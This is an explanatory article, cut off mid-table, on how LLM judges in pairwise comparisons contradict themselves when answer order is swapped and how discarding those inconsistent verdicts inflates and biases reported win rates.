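# Selection bias from discarding inconsistent verdicts in LLM-judge comparisons

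## How does an LLM judge produce a win rate, and what is an inconsistent verdict?

An LLM judge is a language model that reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Companies and researchers use these judges to compare chatbots, check whether a round of training helped, and rank models on leaderboards. The result is usually a win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's answer beat the other's.

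LLM judging spread because much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer. A short program can mark a multiple-choice test but not a travel blog post. Human readers can mark the post, but that takes time and money. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of LLM judges, found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. A judge can also grade each answer alone, but Zheng and colleagues warned that separate grades may miss small differences between two answers. Showing the judge both answers at once avoids that problem, but one answer has to come first, and the order can affect the verdict.

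### One comparison, and why order matters

Each comparison uses a prompt and two answers, one from model A and one from model B. The evaluator pastes all three into a template and sends it to the judge. One early template shows the question, followed by the answers of "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 based on its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The answer with the higher score wins. With other templates, the judge picks a letter directly, A or B, and some allow a tie. The evaluator repeats this for every prompt in the test set, then divides A's wins by the number of prompts to get A's win rate.

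Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, tested how the win rate changes when the two answers swap positions. They took 80 questions, with answers from ChatGPT and from Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, and ran the template in both orders. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. With ChatGPT as the judge, the bias favored the second answer and was much larger. Vicuna won 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

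That last figure is 66 questions out of 80. Anyone who wanted to announce that Vicuna beats ChatGPT needed only to print Vicuna's answer second and let ChatGPT do the judging. The template had even told the judge not to let the order affect its judgment. (Order does not always matter this much. GPT-4 gave Vicuna 92.5% against Alpaca-13B, another open chatbot, whichever came first.)

### Asking twice

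The usual remedy is the two-order protocol, in which the evaluator sends every pair of answers to the judge twice, swapping their order the second time. The verdict is consistent if the judge picks the same answer both times. It is inconsistent if the judge picks A once and B once, which happens when it chooses whichever answer is first in both calls, or whichever is second in both.

Four counts describe the outcome:

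- W, the pairs that A wins in both orders;
- L, the pairs that A loses in both orders;
- I, the pairs with an inconsistent verdict;
- N, all pairs, so that N = W + L + I.

The inconsistency share, f = I/N, is the fraction of pairs on which the judge's two verdicts contradict each other. It varies widely with the judge and the answers. When Wang and colleagues compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, swapping the order of the answers changed the outcome on 37 of 80 questions with GPT-4 as the judge and on 66 of 80 with ChatGPT as the judge. Their counts also include questions where a tie in one order became a win in the other.

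### One data set, four procedures

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, giving W = 30, L = 10 and I = 60. Its inconsistency rate is high (f = 0.6), though lower than ChatGPT's on Vicuna. The evaluator can use any of three rules to turn these counts into a single win rate.

| Rule | What an inconsistent verdict counts for | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent-only win rate | Nothing: the pair leaves the data | W/(W+L) | 30/40 = 75% | 25% |
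| Half-credit win rate | Half a win for each model | (W+I/2)/N | 60/100 = 60% | 40% |
| Double-win rate | No win for either, but the pair stays in the denominator | W/N | 30/100 = 30% | 10% |

Every row uses the same answers, judge and 200 calls, so the win rates differ only because the sixty contradictory pairs are counted differently. A reader who sees only "75%" will think A is much better than B, while one who sees only "30%" may well think A is worse, unless B's 10% is also reported.

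The half-credit rate is also A's ordinary win rate averaged over the two orders. The judge made 2N calls, and A won both calls on each of its W pairs and one call on each of the I pairs. A therefore won 2W + I calls in all, and (2W + I)/2N equals (W + I/2)/N. Counting outright wins only, the same average for Vicuna is 37.5% with GPT-4 as the judge and 42.5% with ChatGPT, although the two judges' results were very different in either single order.

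Another option is to call the judge once per pair and choose the order by coin toss, which takes half as many calls. If the judge always gives the same verdict for the same prompt, A in the example is certain to win 30 pairs and lose 10, and has a one-half chance of winning each of the other 60. Its expected win rate is therefore 60%, the same as the half-credit rate.

Any single run will differ somewhat from that figure. The coin tosses alone give the number of wins a standard deviation of √(60 × ¼), or about 3.9, so a run on 100 pairs can easily give 56% or 64%. On 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.4 percentage points. With a single call per pair, the evaluator cannot measure f at any sample size, because they never learn which verdicts would have flipped.

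A fixed order is worse because it biases the win rate, and collecting more data does not reduce that bias. If all sixty inconsistent verdicts go to whichever answer is shown first, A scores 90% when the evaluator always shows it first and 30% when the evaluator always shows it second.

### The conservative rule

The best-known way of handling the second call comes from Zheng and colleagues. They tested three judges on pairs of very similar answers, and even GPT-4, the most consistent, gave the same result after a swap in only 65% of cases. They therefore counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and otherwise called the pair a tie. They described this approach as conservative and used it in their own experiments. They also mentioned a "more aggressive" alternative, assigning positions at random, which they thought could work at a large scale.

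Calling the pair a tie does not settle the win rate, because the evaluator must still decide how to count ties. Dropping them gives the consistent-only rate, counting each as half a win gives the half-credit rate, and keeping them in the denominator with no credit gives the double-win rate. One plot in the same work shows win rates "w/o tie", which under the conservative rule amounts to the consistent-only rate. Two evaluators who apply the conservative rule to identical verdicts can therefore report different win rates, one 75% and the other 30%.

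### What published protocols do

All of these choices are in current use, often with only a sentence or two of explanation.

Some protocols discard inconsistent verdicts. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced MRMBench, a benchmark for reward models (the models that score answers during training). To check the benchmark against real outcomes, they trained language models with those reward models and measured win rates with a judge that saw each pair of answers in both orders. They discarded inconsistent samples and calculated the win rate as a model's wins divided by the total number of samples minus the number discarded.

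*Rehearse* (2026), a paper on systems that run their own machine-learning research, uses a similar rule called "strict consensus", where the judge abstains if its two verdicts disagree. It reports coverage, the fraction of pairs that receive a verdict, alongside the accuracy on those pairs. For a judge that must choose, coverage is 1 − f. Strict consensus is attractive because it cut the spread between repeated runs from 5.1 points to 1.7.

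*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents Lit2Test, a benchmark of research proposals. Its judge compared 1,200 pairs of proposals in both orders, and 250 pairs were order-sensitive. The ranking excludes those pairs. It comes from a Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise wins into one score per model, fitted to the other 950. The stated reason for the exclusion is that averaging the two orders would hide the judge's inability to resolve the pair.

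Lit2Test also publishes the counts, so readers can apply the other rules. GPT-5.2 won 424 stable comparisons, lost 49 and had 127 order-sensitive ones. Its win rate is 89.6% if the 127 are discarded, 81.3% if each counts as half a win, and 70.7% if they count toward the total but not as wins. Counting the 250 pairs as ties changed the size of the lead but not the ranking of the four models in the benchmark.

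Other protocols give half credit. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, follow the conservative rule and then count each tie as half a win, which they call an adjusted win rate. Their tuned model reached 65.9% against its untuned version on one of two test sets. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of several judge models, also scores a reversed pair as 0.5.

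*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses judges to pick the best of several candidate solutions. When the verdicts from the two orders disagree, it chooses one of the two candidates at random. On average, this also gives each candidate half credit, but it adds some noise.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, defines a win most strictly. It runs each pair of answers in both orders and records a win only when the judge prefers the same answer both times. The double-win rate is the number of wins divided by all pairs, while the consistent-only rate is the same number divided by only the pairs with consistent verdicts. Readers therefore need to know the denominator as well as the definition of a win.

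GDPval-AA, a benchmark of 220 professional tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses random order with a single call. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company randomly labels the two submissions A and B, draws one judge from a panel of three for each comparison, counts ties as half a win for each side, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The grading description lists no second, swapped call. This is a defensible use of the budget for a leaderboard with many comparisons, for the reason Zheng and colleagues gave, but it means f is not measured.

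### When the judge may answer "tie"

So far the judge has had to pick a winner. Many templates also let it answer "tie" or "equal", so a pair can also get a win in one order and a tie in the other, or a tie in both.

It is not rare for a judge to pick a winner in one order and call a tie in the other. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles in both orders, with and without an "Equal" option. With the article printed before the two summaries, GPT-5-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 27.1% of pairs when it had to choose a winner. When "Equal" was available, it reversed its preference on only 12.8% of pairs, but on another 26.4% it preferred a summary in one order and answered "Equal" in the other, so total disagreement between the orders rose to 39.2%. It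 named the same winner twice on 48.2% of pairs and answered "Equal" both times on the remaining 12.6%.

Evaluators treat the win-plus-tie pair in at least four ways:

- Lit2Test classes it as order-sensitive and keeps it out of the ranking.
- The conservative rule makes it a tie, worth half a win if ties earn half credit.
- *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), an audit of judges that compare edited images, describes a lenient variant in which the model that won one order keeps the whole win.
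- An evaluator who averages the two calls, with a tie as half a win, arrives at three quarters of a win.

The last of these breaks the equivalence between giving a pair half credit and averaging over the two orders. The two methods give the same number when the judge must choose a winner, but they can differ when it may declare a tie. Random ordering with a single call follows the average. If 26.4% of pairs are of this kind and all of them lean towards the same model, counting each as three quarters of a win instead of half adds 6.6 points to that model's win rate, and counting each as a full win adds 13.2. The real effect will normally be smaller, since some of the pairs will lean the other way. W, L and I are not enough to describe such data, so an evaluator who allows ties has to report the extra outcomes separately or say how they were counted.

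### Selection bias

Unlike the other rules, discarding pairs risks selection bias, which is error that arises because the cases kept for analysis differ systematically from those left out. A consistent-only win rate can be biased whenever the pairs on which the judge contradicts itself are not a random sample of all pairs, for example because they are the pairs where the two models are closest.

*Who Judges Matters* measures how far LLM judges favour answers from particular model families, and its main analysis keeps every pair. Restricting the analysis to consistent pairs raised the measure to 0.211, roughly three times the headline estimate. The paper reports the higher figure only as a sensitivity check and calls the restriction a "post-outcome selection", because a pair's consistency is known only after the judge has answered. The restriction also gave Qwen, one of the judge models, more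 weight in the result, because Qwen supplied many more consistent pairs than Gemma, another judge.

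## On which comparisons do judges contradict themselves?

Judges contradict themselves most often when two answers are close in quality, and more often on some subjects than on others. Discarding inconsistent verdicts therefore leaves a set of pairs that is easier to judge than the full set and has a different mix of subjects.

### How often it happens

A judge's inconsistency rate depends heavily on how alike the answers are. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was consistent in 65% of comparisons between near-identical answers. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in 23.8% of comparisons on the same answers.

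Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, varied how similar the answers were. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability, from Gemini-2.5-Pro to a Llama model with one billion parameters. In the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six. The table shows how often five of the thirteen judges contradicted themselves.

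| Judge | Answers from six unequal models | Six answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

All thirteen judges contradicted themselves more often on the hard version, and for most of them the rate roughly tripled. Feng and colleagues retested one judge with answers written by Qwen3-235B instead, and its rate barely changed, from 38.8% to 38.6%. SAGE counts a tie in one order and a win in the other as a contradiction, so these rates include more than outright reversals.

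People are inconsistent on such answers too. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge a sample of the same material, and the verdicts from the two orders differed on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. A different student judged each order, so these figures combine any effect of order with ordinary differences of opinion. Those differences can be large. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where 105 computer scientists compared AI-written research proposals, the experts agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time.

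Newer judges still contradict themselves often when the answers are nearly the same. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same advertisement at one of four places in chatbot answers. They asked eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the versions on six points, such as how smoothly they read, and told them to answer "Tie" whenever they were uncertain. Swapping the order of the two versions still changed the verdict in 31.4% of cases on average, and in 24.4% for the most stable judge.

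### Closeness in quality

The SAGE results suggest that judges struggle when answers are equally good, but answers from one model also share a style, which could contribute to the difficulty. To separate the effect of quality from that of style, researchers need to know how much the two answers differ in quality, ideally from a source other than the judge.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges. For part of this data, the judges compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chatbot questions. GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet were the most consistent on MT-Bench, at 82%, and Claude-3-Haiku was among the least, at 57%. Every judge's consistency was lowest for models with win rates near 50% and rose as win rates moved toward 0% or 100%.

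This looks like strong evidence, but part of the curve follows from arithmetic. Shi and colleagues did not have separate quality ratings. They defined the quality gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and they calculated the win rate from the same verdicts, with half credit for inconsistent ones. In the notation of the previous section, and leaving ties aside, the gap is

|(W + I/2)/N − 1/2| = |W − L|/2N.

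The difference between W and L cannot exceed their sum, which is (1 − f)N. The gap is therefore at most (1 − f)/2, so f is at most 1 − 2 × gap. A model with a 90% win rate has a gap of 0.4, so at most 20% of its pairs can be inconsistent, whatever causes the inconsistency.

The high ends of the U are therefore guaranteed, but the dip in the middle is not, because a model could win half its comparisons and lose the other half with no contradictions. The dip may also occur because some models have win rates near 50% as a result of the judge's inconsistency. A judge that always picks the answer in the same position gives every model a half-credit win rate of 50%, even when some models are much better than others.

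Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoid this circularity by using human ratings. They took 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays that human graders had scored from 1 to 6. Six small judges compared the texts in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. They then sorted the pairs by the gap between the human ratings and looked at the quarter with the smallest gaps and the quarter with the largest. The table shows how often each judge picked the same text in both orders.

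| Judge | School texts, closest | School texts, farthest | Essays, closest | Essays, farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 94% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |

In both collections, all six judges were more consistent on the farthest pairs than on the closest. Discarding GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent verdicts on the school texts would remove 34% of the pairs in the closest quarter but only 4% of those in the farthest.

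The essay grades are coarse, and 28% of the essay pairs had the same grade. Without those pairs, all six judges were still less consistent on essays one grade apart than on essays two or more grades apart. The study's main weakness is that it used small judges on school material, while most evaluators use larger judges on chatbot answers. SAGE covers larger judges and chatbot answers, but has no human rating for each pair. The two studies have different weaknesses, and both found that judges are less consistent when the texts are closer in quality, so this finding is well supported.

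A simple model shows why judges should contradict themselves on close pairs. Suppose the judge scores each answer, then adds a bonus, b, to whichever is in the position it favours. Let d be answer A's lead over answer B before the bonus. A's margin is d + b when A is in the favoured position and d − b when B is. The verdict changes with the order exactly when d is between −b and b, which means the gap between the answers is smaller than the bonus. This would explain why the order made no difference to GPT-4's win rate for Vicuna against Alpaca, a much weaker chatbot.

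Real judges are noisier than this, so the boundary is blurred. Ai and colleagues include a similar order term in the Bradley-Terry model they fit to their data. The size of the bonus determines which pairs an evaluator loses, and a small bonus removes only very close pairs. Gemma-3-4B behaves as if its bonus were huge, and it contradicted itself on 54% of even the school-text pairs that were farthest apart.

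### Similar wording is not equal quality

Zarei and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict all this. When their four judges had to choose a winner between newspaper summaries, the pairs on which the verdict flipped were barely more similar than the consistent ones. The share of flipped pairs ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b, an open OpenAI model, to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

An embedding turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity between the two lists in a pair, which approaches 1 as they line up, averaged 0.876 for flipped pairs and 0.868 for consistent pairs, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. In three of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the flipped pairs were slightly less similar than the consistent ones. A second measure, which compares the structure of the meaning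 rather than the wording, gave 0.375 for flipped pairs and 0.371 for consistent pairs.

If similarity were a good stand-in for closeness in quality, the inconsistent pairs here would be nearly a random sample, and discarding them would do little harm. There are two reasons to doubt that.

Both summaries in a pair covered the same article and were held to about a tenth of its length, so nearly all pairs were very similar. Zarei and colleagues conclude that the summaries differed so little in quality that position often decided the verdict. The difference in similarity between flipped pairs and the rest also varied. In the three combinations with the most flips, between 46% and 53% of pairs, the flipped pairs were more similar by about 0.02, more than twice the overall difference.

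The other reason is that the similarity of two texts doesn't determine how close they are in quality. Two solutions to a maths problem may match word for word except for the final number, which is right in one and wrong in the other. Two poems on the same theme may be equally good but share hardly a phrase. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so nobody knows how far apart in quality their summaries were.

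The other studies include real examples of both cases. The versions in *LLMAdBench* are almost identical in wording, yet human readers had clear overall preferences about where the advertisement should go. They disliked having it at the start, and the preferences barely changed when Ai and colleagues estimated them from separate halves of the data. The school texts that Brocai and Becker used were separate extracts, and consistency still rose with the gap in the human ratings. Evaluators who want to know whether discarding pairs has removed the close ones should therefore have people rate a sample of the pairs, because text similarity does not show how close people would rate them.

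### The prompt layout also matters

Whether a pair flips depends on the prompt as well as the answers. Zarei and colleagues ran every comparison with the article before the two summaries, which put it next to the first one, and again with the article after them, which put it next to the second.

Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52.3% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders on only 1.0%. With the article last, those figures were 7.2% and 25.5%. Judges favoured the position next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, though in one of the seven the difference was only a percentage point.

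Whether a judge contradicts itself on a pair of answers depends partly on the layout of the prompt. On the same 1,200 pairs of summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 contradicted itself on 639 with the article first and on 392 with the article last. At least 247 pairs would therefore be discarded under the first layout but kept under the second.

The preference for the answer next to the source text may not apply to other tasks. In Brocai and Becker's essay prompt, the source article and the assignment came before both essays, so the first essay was nearer to the article. Four of the six judges still favoured the second essay in most of their inconsistent verdicts. An evaluator has to measure the direction of the bias for each judge and prompt.

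### Position bias or chance?

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a judge with no position bias can still contradict itself. Suppose it prefers A with probability p whichever answer comes first. Two calls then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 18% when p is 0.9. Random contradictions are therefore also more common when the answers are close in quality, so this pattern by itself cannot show whether position bias or randomness caused the contradictions.

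Two other signs can distinguish position bias from chance. When the judge must pick a winner, chance alone cannot push the expected inconsistency rate above 50%, and it should favour each position equally often. Gemma-3-4B's verdicts fit neither pattern. It contradicted itself on 91% of the closest school texts, and virtually all of those inconsistent verdicts favoured the text shown first. GPT-5.4-mini was less extreme overall, but its inconsistent verdicts were just as one-sided. They favoured the first text 97% of the time on the school texts and only 3% of the time on the essays.

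A more direct test is to repeat the same call. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI judges compare 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. These inconsistent verdicts were concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge the rate exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 pairs.

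These figures reflect more than randomness, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, which changed the prompt. The paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so it is hard to tell how much of the flipping came from position. Sampling caused a large part of it, since the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9% when the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, was set to zero.

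A 14% flip rate implies a higher inconsistency rate. If 14% of verdicts on a question go against the majority, two separate calls disagree with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%.

Zarei and colleagues separate the two causes more cleanly. For 50 of the articles, they sent each prompt three times and recorded how often the verdict changed, then compared this with the effect of swapping the order of the summaries. The judges had to pick a winner, and the article came after the summaries in the prompt.

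| Judge | Verdict changed when the same prompt was repeated | Verdict flipped when the order was swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

If the order had no effect, swapping it would be the same as repeating the comparison, and the two columns would match. Chance explains almost none of GPT-4o-mini's flips, but it could account for more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's. GPT-OSS-120b's flips with this layout were split almost evenly between the first summary and the second, which is consistent with chance causing many of them.

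GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, the two judges with more random variation, are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Evaluators cannot always turn off the randomness in such models. For example, OpenAI's API has no temperature setting for GPT-5-mini.

Shi and colleagues found a similar range in repeated trials on older judges. They sent each prompt three times and measured how often the judge gave its most common answer. GPT-4o scored 100% after rounding on MT-Bench but gave consistent verdicts across the two orders on only 76% of pairs, so position explains nearly all its contradictions there. Claude-3-Haiku scored 89%, which implies that two identical calls disagree about 22% of the time, ignoring the rare cases where three trials give three different answers. It contradicted itself on 43% of pairs after a swap, so chance may explain about half of those contradictions.

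Chance affects which pairs are kept as well as which are discarded. When an unbiased judge is equally likely to choose either answer, it will pick the same winner in both orders half the time. The evaluator then keeps the pair as a consistent win for one side, although the judge had no preference. Judging each pair once in each order therefore catches only some of these random verdicts. Repeating each order several times would catch more but require more judge calls.

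### Ties change what counts as a good rate

A consistency rate means little without knowing what chance alone would produce, and that depends on how often the judge answers "tie". Imagine a judge that ignores the answers, says "tie" with probability t, and otherwise picks each position equally often. If two ties count as consistent, its verdicts agree across the two orders with probability

t² + (1 − t)²/2.

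The consistency rate expected by chance is 50% for a judge that never calls a tie. It falls to 33% when a third of the verdicts are ties, then rises again, reaching 66% when 80% are ties. A consistency rate of 66% is therefore no better than chance for a judge that calls ties this often, though it would be much better than chance for a judge that never does.

Without position bias, any judge's expected consistency is at least 33% with three options and 50% with two, however random the judge is. Claude-v1's 23.8% is below both limits, so randomness is not a good explanation for it. With position bias, consistency can be lower. A judge that ignores the answers and picks the first one 90% of the time would be consistent on only 18% of pairs.

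Judges differ widely in how readily they call a tie, even with the same instructions. In *LLMAdBench*, on pairs without a sponsorship label that human readers had called ties, GPT-5.4 also answered "Tie" 3.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 38.2%. The two judges' swap rates therefore have different chance levels. The two benchmarks in Shi and colleagues' *Judging the Judges* are also hard to compare, because only DevBench allowed ties according to the main text, but only MT-Bench did according to the appendix.

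A judge can also look reliable on a question because it usually declares a tie. In one version of their experiment, Zarei and colleagues let the judges answer "Equal" and had them assess each quality separately after writing notes. The judges' verdicts differed between the two orders on 4.0% of pairs for fluency and 42.7% for informativeness (medians across judges and layouts). The judges mostly called the summaries equally fluent in both orders, but they named winners more often on informativeness and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

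### Some subjects lose more pairs than others

Inconsistency also varies by subject. On the hard version of SAGE, GPT-5-Chat contradicted itself on 28.7% of maths pairs and 58.3% of pairs in Focus, a category of general requests. If an evaluator started with 100 pairs of each kind and discarded the inconsistent ones, about 71 maths pairs and 42 Focus pairs would remain, making the sample 63% maths instead of 50%.

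Closeness in quality may not explain all of the contradictions. Claude-3-Haiku contradicted itself less on maths in the hard version of SAGE (29.2%) than in the easy one (36.7%), the opposite of the trend everywhere else. One possible reason is that six answers from the same model often reach the same result, so the judge can easily call a tie in both orders. Feng and colleagues do not break the rates down in a way that would settle this.

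Which subjects lose the most pairs also depends on the judge. In Yagubyan's trials, GPT-4o-mini was least stable on coding, with a flip rate of 39%, and never changed its verdict on ethics. GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 22% on coding and 27% on ethics. Each category had only two to four questions, so these figures are rough. If discarding removes a larger share of pairs from some subjects than from others, it changes how much each subject counts in the overall result. A model that is better at maths than at general requests can then score higher or lower without any change in its answers. An evaluator can check for this by reporting the share of inconsistent verdicts for each subject as well as overall.

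## How much does dropping inconsistent verdicts change a win rate?

When the judge has to pick a winner, dropping inconsistent verdicts multiplies a model's lead over 50% by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of verdicts that are inconsistent. If the judge contradicts itself on half the pairs, a half-credit win rate of 55% becomes a consistent-only rate of 60%. With two models, the same one stays ahead but its lead looks bigger. A ranking of several models can also change order, because the multiplier can differ between models.

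### Where the multiplier comes from

With a forced choice, A's lead over 50% under half credit is

(W + I/2)/N − 1/2 = (2W + I − N)/2N = (W − L)/2N,

because N = W + L + I. If the evaluator drops the inconsistent pairs, only W + L pairs remain, and the lead is

W/(W + L) − 1/2 = (W − L)/2(W + L).

The two leads have the same W − L on top and differ only in the number of pairs they divide by. Since W + L equals (1 − f)N,

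consistent-only rate − 1/2 = (half-credit rate − 1/2)/(1 − f).

In the earlier example with W = 30, L = 10 and I = 60, the half-credit lead over 50% is 10 points and f is 0.6. Dividing 10 by 1 − f, or 0.4, gives a lead of 25 points, which matches the consistent-only win rate of 75%. This relationship is arithmetic, so it holds regardless of why the judge contradicted itself or how unevenly the contradictions are spread across subjects.

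The table applies the formula to some measured inconsistency rates. Some rows come from Feng and colleagues, who tested three small judges on 1,120 pairs of answers from SAGE. The others come from Zarei and colleagues' forced-choice tests on newspaper summaries.

| Judge | Material | Inconsistent | Multiplier | A half-credit 55% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | SAGE | 76.2% | 4.2 | 71.0% |
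| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries, article first | 53.2% | 2.1 | 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries, article last | 48.6% | 1.9 | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | SAGE | 44.4% | 1.8 | 59.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | SAGE | 25.3% | 1.3 | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries, article last | 23.7% | 1.3 | 56.6% |

For the SAGE rates, which include win-plus-tie pairs, the formula works provided that each dropped pair would otherwise have earned half a win.

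A small change to the prompt can change the multiplier a lot. Zarei and colleagues reran DeepSeek-V3.1 with a prompt that allowed the answer "Equal". With the article first, the judge used that option on only one of 1,200 pairs, but its inconsistency rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. This raised the multiplier from 2.1 to 3.3, so a half-credit lead of 5 points would appear as 10.7 points with the original prompt and 16.6 with the new one. Rerunning the same prompt changes the multiplier less. Three passes with GPT-5-mini on 50 of the articles gave inconsistency rates between 42.3% and 46.3%, so the multiplier stayed between 1.7 and 1.9.

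### Undoing it

A reader who knows f can reverse the calculation:

half-credit rate = 1/2 + (1 − f) × (consistent-only rate − 1/2).

In Lit2Test, the benchmark of research proposals, 127 of GPT-5.2's 600 comparisons were order-sensitive, and it won 89.6% of the 473 stable ones. Multiplying its 39.6-point lead over 50% by 473/600 reduces the lead to 31.3 points, which gives the same 81.3% win rate as the raw counts. Multiplying the consistent-only win rate by the same fraction, 1 − f, gives the share of all pairs that a model won in both orders.

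Without f, the half-credit rate could be anywhere between 50% and the reported figure. A consistent-only rate of 75% might come from a judge that gave no inconsistent verdicts, or from one that gave 30 wins, 10 losses and thousands of inconsistent verdicts.

### When is the larger figure right?

The formula does not show which rate is closer to what most readers want to know, namely how often A's answer is really better. Suppose all the consistent verdicts are correct, and let q be the share of inconsistent pairs on which A's answer is better. Then

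true share = (1 − f) × consistent-only rate + f × q.

Dropping the inconsistent pairs gives the right win rate if q, the share of those pairs on which A is better, equals A's win rate on the consistent pairs. Counting each inconsistent pair as half a win for A gives the right win rate if q is one half.

Dropping inconsistent verdicts is sometimes the right correction. Suppose A's answer is better on 60% of prompts, but the judge ignores the answers and picks by position on a random half of all prompts. Counting each inconsistent verdict as half a win gives A a win rate of 55%, because the position bias halves A's lead over 50%. Dropping those verdicts restores the rate to 60%.

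Real judges contradict themselves more on close pairs, so the pairs with inconsistent verdicts are not a random subset. Two simple models of a judge show how far off each win rate can be as a result.

### A judge that is noisy

In the first model, the judge's two calls are independent and each is partly random. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds z back into a probability. Let x be the log-odds that the judge picks A when position plays no role, and let b be the bonus, in log-odds, for the favoured position. The judge picks A with probability σ(x + b) when A is in the favoured position and σ(x − b) when B is.

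Because the calls are independent, the odds multiply:

P(A wins both)/P(A loses both) = e^(x+b) × e^(x−b) = e^(2x).

The consistent-only win rate is therefore σ(2x), because the position bonus cancels and x is doubled. If the judge had no position bonus and would pick A 60% of the time, the odds of A winning a call would be 1.5. The odds of A winning both calls rather than losing both would be 1.5² = 2.25, which is a win rate of 69.2%.

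| Position bonus b | Inconsistent | Half-credit rate | Consistent-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 60.0% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 59% | 57.9% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 78% | 54.3% | 69.2% |

Dropping inconsistent verdicts has a real advantage. The consistent-only rate does not change as position bias grows, while the half-credit rate drifts towards 50%. But the consistent-only rate is 69.2% even for a judge with no position bias, because the judge has in effect voted twice and the evaluator has kept only the pairs of votes that agree.

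If x were the same for every prompt, an evaluator could take the square root of W/L and convert the resulting odds to a probability. In every row of the table, this gives √2.25 = 1.5, or 60%. The method fails when x varies between prompts, as it does in practice. Suppose an unbiased noisy judge picks A 50% of the time on half the prompts and 90% of the time on the other half. Its average is 70%, but the consistent-only rate is 80.3% and the square-root method gives 66.9%. Undoing the multiplier with f = 0.34 gives exactly 70%.

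The assumption that the calls are independent is also doubtful for many judges. Zarei and colleagues calculated what DeepSeek-V3.1's inconsistency rate would have been if allowing "Equal" had changed each verdict independently. Their calculation gave 52.0% with the article first and 40.7% with it last, but the observed rates were 69.8% and 30.8%. The judge's overall preference for a position had shifted, so many verdicts changed together.

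### A judge with a threshold

At the opposite extreme, the judge from the previous section has a fixed position bonus and no randomness, so it gives inconsistent verdicts whenever the gap in quality is smaller than the bonus. If A's lead in quality across prompts follows a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 1, A is better on 59.9% of prompts.

| Threshold | Inconsistent | Half-credit rate | Consistent-only rate |
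|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 58.7% | 63.9% |
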